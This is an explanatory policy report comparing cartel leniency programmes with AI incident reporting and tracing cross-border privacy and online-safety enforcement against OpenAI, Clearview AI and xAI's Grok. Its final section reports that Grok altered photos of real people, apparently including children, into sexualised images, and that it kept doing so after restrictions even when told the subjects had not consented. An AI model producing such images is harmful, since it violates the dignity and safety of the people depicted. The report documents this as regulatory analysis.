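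The United States started the first programme in 1978. According to Hammond (2010), a senior Justice Department official, the original version "was simply not producing cases". The department revised it in 1993 to make immunity automatic for firms that met the conditions and to extend protection to their employees, and applications rose twentyfold. The EU's 1996 rules required "decisive evidence" and left firms unsure what they would get, so few came forward before an investigation began. In 2002 the Commission promised immunity to the first firm with enough evidence to justify a raid.

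Many authorities came to depend on such confessions. The OECD's background note *Challenges and Co-Ordination of Leniency Programmes* (2018) reports that confessions led to about half of the cartel cases in Canada, Germany and South Korea and up to 80% in the EU. The OECD says that, to work, a programme needs a real risk that the authority will find the cartel without help, heavy penalties for firms that stay silent, and rules clear enough for a firm to predict its treatment.

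### One confession, several audiences

Immunity for a member of an international cartel in one country does not bind authorities in any other, and the member's confession can alert them. After Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru exchanged information from leniency applications, authorities opened several investigations into members of the same cartel across Latin America. A regional body used information that Ecuador had received from an applicant to fine cartel members.

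Suppose a cartel operates in four countries. Each country would fine a member 100 and has a 30% chance of detecting the cartel unaided. A member that stays silent would pay 30 per country on average, or 120 in total. If it confesses in only one country, it pays nothing there, but the authorities in the other three hear of the cartel and their chance of catching the member rises to 90%, so it would pay 270 on average.

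| What the firm does | Cost in the first country | Average cost in each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Confesses in one country only | 0 | 90 | 270 |
| Confesses in all four, but second in three, with half the fine | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Gets immunity in all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These invented numbers illustrate the calculation the firm's lawyers have to make. Confessing in just one country is better than silence only if the chance of being caught in each of the other countries stays below 40%. Confessing everywhere is the best choice if the firm is first in every country, but it can be worse than silence if another cartel member confesses first in three of them.

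Distrust between cartel members makes silence more costly. Suppose there is an even chance that another member will confess first in all four countries, in which case a silent firm would certainly be fined. Its risk of a fine then rises from 30% to 65% in each country, and its total expected fines rise from 120 to 260. This gives the firm a strong reason to apply for leniency in all four countries at once rather than in only one.

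Victims' claims, however, discourage firms from confessing. If customers could recover 200 in total once they knew of the cartel, a firm that confessed would pay 200 even with immunity from every fine. Staying silent would cost it an expected 180, which is 120 in fines plus 60 for the 30% chance of paying the 200. American courts can order a cartel member to pay three times the harm it caused, so in 2004 Congress let firms with immunity pay only the actual harm if they cooperated with the plaintiffs.

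A firm that confesses to a cartel can face several enforcers even in one country. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper on why AI developers may hesitate to work together, lists the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs as those who can enforce American antitrust law. A Justice Department immunity letter does not bind other agencies, even over bribes the firm paid to further the cartel it reported.

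A firm that confesses to a cartel in several jurisdictions can lose its place in line for immunity in one of them, as the logistics company DHL did in Italy. In June 2007 DHL applied to the European Commission for immunity over a cartel in air, sea and road freight, and in July it sent a shorter application to Italy's competition authority. The Commission kept only the air freight case and left the rest to national authorities. The Italian authority had read DHL's July application as covering sea and air but not road, and by the time DHL corrected this, two other firms had applied. One of them, Schenker, received full immunity in the Italian road freight case, while DHL received a 49% reduction in its fine. In 2016 the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU and national programmes are independent of each other and that the Italian authority had no duty to ask the Commission or DHL about the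 mismatch.

The Swiss bank UBS had a different problem, because its conduct broke more than one kind of law. Lapenta (2023) reports in *The future of leniency programmes*, another OECD note, that immunity saved UBS from a €2.5 billion EU antitrust fine over a cartel in financial products tied to Japanese interest rates. But the US Justice Department, which *ne bis in idem* does not bind, prosecuted the bank for wire fraud, and UBS also paid fines to an American commodities regulator and Britain's financial regulator.

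Researchers disagree about whether having more enforcers leads to fewer confessions. *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation* (Choi and Gerlach, 2010) models firms that meet in several national markets. In the model, if national authorities prosecute without coordination, firms report less and sustain their cartels more easily. Sharing information does not always help, because very extensive sharing can also reduce reporting. Others argue that more enforcers make leniency more attractive, since a firm that stays silent has more fines to fear. Both effects appear in the example above, where additional countries make it riskier to stay silent but also riskier to confess in only some of them.

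### Markers, waivers and simultaneous raids

Authorities have responded mostly by making it easier to confess in several places at once. Many issue a marker, which records the date and time of a firm's application and holds its place in line while it gathers evidence. A firm with four markers can investigate itself without worrying that a rival will get ahead of it. Countries differ in how much the firm must reveal and how long it has to finish.

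Business groups have proposed a single marker that would count in every participating country, much as an international patent application secures priority in many patent offices. The OECD noted in 2018 that almost nothing had come of the idea. One problem is that a firm could reserve first place in a country where it knows nothing about the cartel, which would discourage a better-informed member from coming forward there. The EU has since adopted a narrower solution, which lets a firm that applies to the Commission send short summaries to national authorities. If the Commission then drops part of the case, the firm's full national application counts from the date of its summary. The summary must cover the same products, countries and period as the application to the Commission, so DHL's dispute could still arise today.

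Applicants can also sign a confidentiality waiver, which allows authorities in different countries to discuss what the firm has told them. The American Antitrust Institute's *Breakout Report International Cartels* lists waivers and markers among the changes that helped enforcement against international cartels. The firm controls who learns what through the waiver, and has a reason to sign one once it has applied everywhere. Without a waiver, many cooperation agreements restrict the exchange of leniency information, because authorities recognise that sharing it freely would deter applicants.

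Authorities sometimes search companies in several countries at once so that employees elsewhere don't hear of the first raid and destroy documents. Volkswagen's staff deleted files when they had several days' warning of a preservation notice. But coordinated raids can create conflicting instructions for a firm applying for leniency. Some authorities require it to leave the cartel before it applies, while others tell it to carry on as normal until they are ready to search.

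Coordination between different kinds of enforcer is rarer. In 2020, Britain's competition authority and Serious Fraud Office agreed that the fraud office would not try to prosecute people to whom the competition authority had promised immunity for related offences, though in theory it still could. Brazil's competition authority works closely with prosecutors on their respective leniency programmes. No such arrangement protected the bank in the UBS case.

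### The fall in applications

If overlapping enforcement discourages confession, leniency applications should fall as programmes multiply, and at first sight they did. Lapenta reports that they fell by 58% in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021, and by 65% across all 51 jurisdictions that supplied complete figures. The pandemic does not explain the whole decline, because the average had already fallen by 42% in 2019.

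The fall has since partly reversed. OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016. Newer OECD figures, which leave out the United States, show a rise of 58% in 2023 and a drop of 20% in 2024. Compounding the yearly changes puts the 2024 total a little over a third below that of 2015. *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, quotes a senior Commission official who considers the volume of applications "healthy".

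Lapenta lists several explanations and concludes that none is enough alone. The most hopeful is that leniency worked so well that fewer firms now form cartels. Economists who studied American cases found that cartel discoveries jumped after the 1993 reform and then fell back, as one would expect if firms had been deterred. But nobody can count hidden cartels, and some estimates suggest the undetected share has stayed high and roughly stable for decades.

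A less comforting explanation is that authorities relied on confessions and neglected their own investigations. A firm that no longer expects to be investigated has less to gain from confessing. In the example, if the chance of detection fell from 30% to 10%, the expected cost of staying silent would fall from 120 to 40.

Growth in private damages claims may have made confessing more expensive. In a laboratory experiment, players who faced damages claims applied for leniency less often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Applications also fell in the United States, which had no comparable change in its damages rules. The effect of criminal penalties is also uncertain. Applications in Australia dropped after the country introduced prison sentences in 2009, but in the United States they rose greatly in the 1990s alongside tougher criminal enforcement.

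Firms and their lawyers also complain about the work involved. In a survey from 2019 and 2020, 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators blamed the decline mainly on the administrative burden and the demands of cooperation. Applying to several authorities at once increases that burden, because the company has to translate documents, send witnesses abroad and meet each authority's deadlines. Generous settlements may also have contributed to the decline, because a firm can wait until an authority has a strong case and still get a discount.

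The figures are only weak evidence that overlap suppressed confessions. The number of countries with programmes kept growing both while applications fell and when they recovered in 2022 and 2023, so that growth cannot by itself explain both changes. As Lapenta points out, the number of applications is also a poor measure of success, because one well-documented confession can be more useful than many poorly documented ones.

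### Voluntary reports of AI failures

An AI developer deciding whether to report an incident faces much the same choice as a cartel member deciding whether to confess. If the chatbot company in the opening example told only the FTC about its leak, the privacy authorities and state attorneys general could learn of it and act, so its lawyers might prefer to tell nobody. A promise of mild treatment from one regulator would not change that advice unless the others made the same promise. The UBS case is a closer parallel than DHL's, because the leak would break several kinds of law and most of the authorities involved have no leniency programme.

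A marker would also be useful because developers may need weeks to understand a failure. A regulator could record that the company came forward before anyone asked, then give it time to find the cause. The EU's failed 1996 rules suggest that such a scheme should spell out the reward in advance, since firms stayed away when they could not predict it.

But a developer has no partner who might confess first. In the cartel example, fear of a partner confessing created most of the pressure, raising the cost of silence from 120 to 260. Employees could create some of that pressure instead. The US Justice Department now offers people who report antitrust crimes up to 30% of the resulting fine, and it paid its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. If a developer's engineers could earn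 such an award, the developer would have good reason to report before they did.

The case for full immunity is also weaker for AI developers than for cartel members. A competition authority gives up one firm's fine in return for evidence against the others, whereas a developer that reports its own failure usually incriminates nobody else. The public still benefits if the report leads to a repair or warns other developers, though that may justify reducing the penalty but not waiving it. Price-fixing is also plainly illegal in most countries, while a developer may not know whether its model's failure broke any law, so it would have to guess at the fines as well as the chance of detection.

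Some antitrust practices would be dangerous to copy. An authority may let a cartel run for a few more weeks while it prepares a raid, but no regulator should let a chatbot keep leaking medical details. The developer would have to fix the fault at once and save a copy of the faulty version, its logs and its test results for investigators.

EU law on damages claims is a more useful precedent. Courts may not order the disclosure of a firm's leniency statement to people suing it, but they can order disclosure of emails, contracts and other records that already existed. A similar rule for AI would protect the developer's written account of the failure and leave the internal test report available to victims. That would remove one reason to write a vague account, although a developer that feared disclosure of the test report would still have a reason not to run the test.

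Compulsory reporting changes a firm's incentives again, because the firm can be penalized for staying silent. It also raises a problem of self-incrimination that leniency avoids. When a firm argued that the EU's leniency rules violated its right not to incriminate itself, the General Court rejected the argument because nobody had forced the firm to apply. A court could not give the same answer to a developer that the law requires to report a serious incident.

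## ChatGPT and Clearview AI: privacy investigations with and without a lead regulator

Under the GDPR, a company that leaks personal data must tell the competent regulator within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. On 20 March 2023, a bug in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. OpenAI reported the leak on time to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The company was about to open an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the Irish regulator would tell the others. Italy's regulator, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press, although it may have affected 440 people in Italy.

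The Garante later fined OpenAI, partly because the company had reported to the wrong authority. A court then cancelled the fine because the Garante was no longer the right authority by the time it made its decision. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches based on photos scraped from the internet, never opened a European base, and at least five European regulators fined it separately.

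### How the one-stop shop works

By default, each national regulator enforces the GDPR in its own country. But if a company has its main or only European base in one country, it deals only with that country's regulator, the lead authority, in cases that affect people in several countries. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop.

The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other regulators whose residents the case affects, and they have four weeks to object. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, takes a binding vote. In 2021 several regulators objected to Ireland's draft decision against WhatsApp, and the Board made Ireland increase the fine, which came to €225 million (PPC Land, 2026). Other regulators can still handle purely local cases, take temporary measures in an emergency, or act if the lead declines to.

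A company with no European base has no lead authority. Every regulator whose residents it affects can investigate and fine it, so in March 2023 OpenAI should have reported its leak to all of them. Renting a postal address in the EU does not change this, because the European Data Protection Board advised in 2024 that a company's main base must be where it actually takes decisions about personal data. Zallone (2026) explains in *L'Europa val bene una birra* that the one-stop shop does not apply if managers take those decisions outside the EU, and that a company claiming it applies has to prove it.

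### Italy's ban

On 30 March 2023, ten days after the leak, the Garante's president issued an emergency order against OpenAI's processing of Italian residents' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. The order went well beyond the leak. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was training models on their data, had no legal basis for that training, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about real people.

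The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April on nine conditions, most with a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven. It had published a notice about training, linked to it where people signed up, and started asking new users for their date of birth. It had also created a form for people who did not want OpenAI to use their data. OpenAI offered the form to users throughout Europe, so the Italian order helped people in countries whose regulators had ordered nothing. A stricter age check, which OpenAI set up later with the identity firm Yoti, covered only Italy.

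According to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision, the investigation also uncovered facts that OpenAI had not published. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but did not start the document justifying its use of personal data until 11 January 2023, and it finished a first draft on 24 February. The company argued that the GDPR had not applied until Europeans discovered ChatGPT and began using it as a service. The Garante answered that OpenAI had offered a free online product to the whole world, and that the law applied from the day of release.

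The ninth condition caused the most trouble. It required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media and agree its content with the Garante first. Instead, OpenAI bought space in two newspapers, arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in one of them and told the Garante afterwards. The Garante objected strongly. OpenAI later called the episode a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no marketing department at the time.

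### A task force that could not decide

Other European regulators soon opened their own inquiries. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists inquiries in Spain, France, Poland and several German states, as well as a complaint about inaccurate data that the privacy group noyb filed in Austria in 2024. In asking the Garante for leniency, OpenAI said that it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023 and had to answer many privacy authorities within a very short time. Nobody seems to have disputed this.

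The European Data Protection Board set up a ChatGPT task force in April 2023 to coordinate the inquiries. Its members drafted a common questionnaire, which could spare OpenAI from answering the same question in several forms. In May 2024 the task force published a report giving its "preliminary views". It divided ChatGPT's use of personal data into stages, from collecting web pages to learning from users' conversations, so that regulators could examine each stage separately. It also warned that telling users ChatGPT makes mistakes does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement. But the task force could not rule against OpenAI, and each country still had to finish its own case.

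### The Irish base and the Italian fine

The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became the company that provided ChatGPT to European users, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's base, which made that regulator the lead authority.

The Garante responded by splitting the case. It sent Ireland the allegation that ChatGPT generated inaccurate personal data, and other ongoing matters. It kept the breaches it considered finished before 15 February, such as the missed notification, which it dated to 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour deadline passed. It fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and announced the fine on 20 December.

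| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training, poor information for the public, no age checks | €9 million |
| Failure to agree and run the information campaign | €5.68 million |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | €320,000 |

Over a third of the fine was therefore for the campaign. The Garante gave OpenAI credit for the changes it had made since the ban and ordered the company to run a new six-month campaign.

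OpenAI challenged the decision in the ordinary court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 in return for a guarantee of the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had lost the power to decide, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

The judge relied on a 2019 Board opinion about companies that open or move a European base during a case. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this covered only continuing breaches, because the Board had written that the questions it was addressing arose mainly from such breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to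 examine a breach in detail before it could tell which regulator had the right to examine it. She also noted that other regulators with open cases had passed their files to Ireland.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, accept that the ruling took the case away from Italy but doubt that it gave Ireland the whole case. A lead authority's power depends on the company having a base in its country, and OpenAI had no base in Ireland when the leak happened. If they are right, no regulator can now punish OpenAI for what it did at ChatGPT's launch. They apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened a European base a month before one of those authorities fined it, that fine and every pending case would fail.

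This objection is serious because the Board chose the final decision as its cut-off partly to prevent cases where no authority thinks it is in charge. The judge quoted that aim but did not show that Ireland could act on the earlier breaches. The regulators that sent their files to Dublin presumably thought Ireland could. Christakis and Monga want the EU's Court of Justice to decide. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land.

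### Whether OpenAI was forum shopping

The dates look suspicious at first. OpenAI formed its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, and the change that defeated the Italian fine came 20 days after the formal charges. OpenAI also chose to report the leak to Ireland before it had any base there, which suggests that it already preferred to deal with the Irish regulator.

The dates make it less likely that OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary to escape the Garante. It formed the subsidiary four days after the leak and six days before the Italian ban, so it was not reacting to the ban. OpenAI says it began preparing the subsidiary before the leak, which is plausible, since few firms decide on a foreign subsidiary and register it that quickly. The timing of the switch to the subsidiary was not a response to the charges either, because the new European privacy notice that took effect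 on 15 February 2024 is dated 15 December 2023, six weeks before the Garante charged OpenAI. If OpenAI had been desperate to escape the Garante, it would hardly have waited almost eleven months to start using the subsidiary. Still, it knew throughout those months that the Italian investigation was open and could expect charges.

The choice of Ireland does not prove much either, since so many American technology firms settle there for tax reasons. It is also unclear how favourable the Irish regulator is to them. Critics point out that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies, although much of the rest is under appeal. In January 2025 an EU court ruled that the regulator had acted unlawfully in refusing to investigate part of a 2018 complaint about Meta. But the regulator also got Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year from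 June 2024. That August it went to court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on such posts. It has since opened an inquiry into Grok's sexualised images, but by June 2026 it had published no decision about ChatGPT's launch.

OpenAI probably set up in Ireland for the usual reasons and later used the legal advantage this gave it, as the law allowed. The Rome court made no finding about the company's motives. It relied on the Irish regulator's recognition of OpenAI's Irish base and did not examine whether staff in Dublin really made the decisions about personal data. The ruling makes forum shopping easier for other companies, which can now work out how long they have to open a base before a regulator finishes its case. They cannot avoid every foreign regulator this way, since the Garante could still issue a temporary emergency order like the one of March 2023.

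### Canada's joint investigation

Canada has no one-stop shop. The federal privacy commissioner enforces a national law, while Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own privacy laws for companies. The federal commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, five days after the Italian ban, and the three provincial regulators joined it within weeks.

The four regulators published one report on 6 May 2026 about the models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They worked as a single group, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The 128-page report covers seven legal issues, according to PPC Land. The regulators concluded that OpenAI had collected too much personal information, lacked valid consent and made factual errors about people. They also found that Canadians had trouble seeing, correcting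 or deleting their data, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*.

These findings overlap heavily with the Italian ones, but the legal question was different. OpenAI had told the Garante that it relied on its "legitimate interest" in training models, which is one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data without consent. Canadian law depends much more on consent, so the same practice could be unlawful in Canada even if the Irish regulator eventually accepts it. The Rome court annulled the Italian decision, but the Canadian report still stands.

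OpenAI faced one joint investigation instead of four separate ones, and the four regulators agreed on the facts. But the investigation took 37 months, compared with the Garante's 19 months from ban to fine. The regulators made recommendations and did not impose a fine. OIPC Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) notes that OpenAI had begun to take steps in response.

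### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview uses personal data in a much simpler way. Its software collects photos of faces from websites and social media and turns each face into a numerical code. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger, and the software returns matching photos with links to the pages where it found them. *The New York Times* made the company widely known in January 2020, when Clearview's database held about three billion images.

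In May 2021 privacy organisations filed complaints about Clearview with regulators in Austria, Britain, France, Greece and Italy. Clearview had no base in any of these countries, so none of the regulators could hand the case to another. Austria found a breach but did not impose a fine. The other four fined Clearview, as did the Netherlands in 2024 after its own investigation.

| Authority | Announced | Fine | Collected |
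|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Nothing, with an appeal pending |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring its order | No known payment |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for non-compliance | No known payment |

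The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million, excluding the extra Dutch penalty. All four also ordered Clearview to stop collecting their residents' data or to delete what it had. Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that European privacy law does not apply to it. It has treated the EU fines as unenforceable, and European regulators have no easy way to collect from a company whose money is in the United States. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, hoping that prosecutors could hold individuals accountable after regulators had failed to enforce their decisions against the company.

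The regulators had more success with Clearview's customers. In February 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using the software. Police forces cannot move abroad to avoid a regulator, and they want to keep the trust of their own courts.

Clearview challenged the British fine in court, and the dispute has concerned only whether British regulators have power over the company. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, ruled for Clearview. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment on territorial and material*, the tribunal accepted that the law could reach a foreign company that monitors people in Britain, but decided that the law did not cover Clearview's processing. Clearview sold only to police and security agencies outside Britain and the EU and to their contractors, according to DLA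 Piper (2025).

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), appealed. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reversed the ruling. The judges held that a private company does not escape the law just because its customers are foreign governments. The case should then have gone back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law. But in December 2025, more than three and a half years after the fine and before any tribunal had examined that question, Clearview received permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

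### A joint investigation with two endings

In July 2020 the ICO and Australia's privacy regulator announced a joint investigation of Clearview. An agreement let them share evidence, and both examined the same scraping and face codes. The Australian regulator published its decision in November 2021. It found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and gave the company 90 days to delete Australians' images. It also found that Clearview had given free trials to several Australian police forces.

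Later the same month, Britain announced plans to fine Clearview just over £17 million. It cut the fine to £7.5 million in May 2022 after hearing the company's objections.

The joint investigation ended in two decisions because no single body could decide for both countries. The British regulator applied the GDPR and the UK GDPR, while the Australian regulator applied the Privacy Act, under which it could order changes but could not impose a fine itself. Clearview had the right to answer the case in each country and to appeal in its courts. Sharing evidence saved the regulators work at the start, but they had to carry out the later stages separately, and those took most of the time.

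The tribunals also disagreed. In May 2023 an Australian tribunal held that Clearview was doing business in Australia and that the Privacy Act covered it. Five months later a British tribunal reached the opposite result under British law. The Australian regulator's win changed little in practice. Clearview dropped its challenge in August 2023, which left the deletion order in force, but a year later the regulator announced it would take no further action against the company.

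Canada's four regulators had finished their own joint investigation of Clearview in February 2021, a year after opening it. That was much faster than the ChatGPT inquiry, perhaps because the facts were simpler. Clearview stopped selling in Canada during the investigation but rejected the findings. In December 2021, the three provincial regulators ordered it to stop collecting their residents' images. The federal commissioner couldn't issue such orders, so the joint investigation benefited from including regulators with different powers.

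### Speed, duplication and changes

Regulators acted faster against OpenAI when there was no lead regulator. The Garante took ten days to stop ChatGPT in Italy. Under the one-stop shop, it would have had to show that the matter was urgent, and its measures would have expired within three months. After Ireland took over in February 2024, other national regulators gave up their cases. By June 2026, no European regulator apart from the Garante had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. This is direct evidence of delay, because regulators stopped work to let Ireland handle the matter, although Ireland may have been investigating in private.

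A lead authority would probably not have sped up the Clearview cases much. The first European fine came about two years after *The New York Times* report, and the main obstacle since then has been collecting the money. A single regulator imposing the whole amount would have found it just as hard to collect.

The Clearview regulators repeated one another's work. Each established that the company had scraped faces without a legal basis and had made it hard for people to see or delete their data. The scraping was already public knowledge, so a fifth investigation could discover little more about it. Each country added mostly local findings, such as the Australian police trials or the experience of French residents who had asked for their data and received little or nothing. In the ChatGPT case, more of the duplicated effort fell on the company, and the regulators learned more, because OpenAI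 answered their questions and had information that outsiders could not have known.

The fines had almost no effect on either company's conduct. OpenAI rewrote its notices and added an objection form a year and a half before the Garante fined it, because it wanted to get back into the Italian market. Clearview had no European market to lose, and the Dutch regulator put its database at more than 30 billion images in 2024, ten times the 2020 figure. The clearest restriction on Clearview's business came from its home country. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois biometric data law and agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States.

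Fines imposed by a lead authority can also be overturned on appeal. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine that the country's regulator had imposed on Amazon as lead authority. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but ruled that the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault.

### New deadlines for cross-border cases

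The GDPR required regulators to cooperate but set few deadlines, and it did not limit how long a lead authority could take to investigate. The EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 in November 2025 to address this. The new rules apply from 2 April 2027.

The lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and send the other regulators a draft decision. It can extend this by up to 12 months if the case is complex. Regulators that agree on a straightforward case can use a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. The lead authority must also send the others an early summary of the main issues, so that they can object before it spends years on the wrong questions. Companies and complainants will get clearer rights to comment, and regulators will be able to close a complaint early if the company has already fixed the problem.

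If these deadlines had applied when Ireland took over the ChatGPT case on 15 February 2024, Ireland would have had to send the other regulators a draft decision by mid-May 2025, or by mid-May 2026 with the full extension. It could still have missed the deadline, but other regulators and complainants would have had a date to hold it to. PPC Land reported that critics of an earlier draft of the reform feared it would slow cases down by creating about ten types of procedure.

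The reform would not have helped with the hardest problems in either case. Its time limits apply to lead authorities, and Clearview has no lead authority. They also do not settle who can punish a company for what it did before it had a European base, the question the Rome court left open.

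## Grok's sexualised images in 2026: separate inquiries on several continents

Italy's privacy regulator took ten days to stop ChatGPT in 2023. In January 2026, some governments acted faster against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it began altering photographs of real people to make them appear undressed.

Besides its own app and website, Grok has an account on Musk's social network X (formerly Twitter), which users can address in public posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, users found that they could give it a photo of a real person and ask for a version with fewer clothes, and Grok would post the result where others could see it. Some of the people pictured were apparently children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. That figure is an estimate by the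 Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and authorities may classify the images differently. Australia's online safety regulator told *The Guardian* in January that the cases it had reviewed for possible child exploitation had so far not met the legal threshold.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool on its platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer "edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

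Investigators needed to find out what X and xAI had tested before they released the feature, what the companies knew about the risk, and who decided to go ahead. The misuse itself was already visible because the pictures were public, whereas investigators had to uncover what Volkswagen's software was doing.

### Responses from 2 January to 17 February

*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) lists most of the January responses below. The European Commission and authorities in ten countries acted within seven weeks.

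| Date in 2026 | Authority | Law or stated ground | Action and later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Investigation, with a search of X's Paris offices on 3 February |
| 3 January | India's IT ministry | Information Technology Act and 2021 rules | Demand for a report on compliance |
| Early January | Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Online safety law | Review of complaints from the public |
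| 10 January | Indonesia's communications ministry | Human rights and dignity | Block on Grok, since lifted |
| 11 January | Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act | Block on Grok, since lifted, and a threat of legal action |
| 12 January | Ofcom, UK | Online Safety Act | Formal case, still open, narrowed in October |
| 12 January | Brazil's federal government | Consumer protection | Request from a consumer institute to suspend Grok |
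| 14 and 16 January | California's attorney general | State law on sexual images and business practices | Investigation, then a cease-and-desist letter |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner | Privacy law | Existing investigation of X extended to xAI |
| Mid-January | The Philippines | Sexual deepfakes | Block on Grok, since lifted |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Formal case, still undecided in December |
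| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | Data protection law | Formal case, still open in October |
| 17 February | Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | Large-scale inquiry |

Several authorities contacted X before opening a formal case. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January, the ICO confirmed on 7 January that it had asked X and xAI for urgent information, and the Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok. In Brazil, a member of congress reported Grok and X to both the federal prosecutors and the data protection authority.

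### Which measures could have changed X's behaviour

The quick measures were blocks, retention orders and a cease-and-desist letter (a formal demand to stop some conduct or face a lawsuit), which authorities can use without first proving a breach of the law. The European and British findings took much longer. By early December the Commission had not decided its case, and Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision as of its last published update, in October.

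Some of the measures came too late to have caused X's January restrictions. California sent its letter two days after the second restriction, and the Commission, the ICO and the Irish regulator opened their formal cases later still. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia came between the two restrictions, so they could have influenced only the second, on 14 January. The French and Indian steps, Ofcom's questions and the Commission's retention order came before both restrictions.

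The regulators acted before X changed the tool, but that does not prove that any of their actions worked. X limited the tool to subscribers on the day of Ofcom's deadline for an explanation, which suggests a link. On the same day, however, three American senators wrote to the heads of Apple and Google, asking them to enforce their terms of service, and losing its place in the two big app stores would have hurt X in every country at once. Newspapers had also been running the story for a week. X's own announcement is better evidence that legal risk probably mattered. The company said it would block requests for such images in places where they are illegal, and a firm worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to follow national borders. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that risk came from Indonesia, Britain or the European Union.

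Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people despite the restrictions, even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

One later change to X clearly resulted from Ofcom's investigation. While examining its evidence, Ofcom found that some users who had not proved they were adults could still reach pornography behind X's age barrier. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the fault as arising only under specific conditions and as not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case.

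X benefited from this repair because Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. On 14 October it stopped investigating whether X had met three sets of duties towards children, on risk assessment, safety and complaints. It made no finding on those duties and reserved the right to return to them. The narrower case may bring a decision sooner, but the public will not learn from it whether X had properly assessed the risks to children.

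X also promised Ofcom in May that it would review reports of hate and terrorist content more quickly, and by October it had met the agreed targets. These commitments do not concern Grok, and Ofcom confirmed that it was handling them separately (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

### Blocking a service before the case is decided

Indonesia blocked Grok a week after Reuters reported the flood of images, and it summoned X's executives for talks. Malaysia's regulator also restricted Grok, calling this a preventive measure that would last until X had effective safeguards. Both governments acted without waiting for a ruling on whether X or xAI had broken the law. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards.

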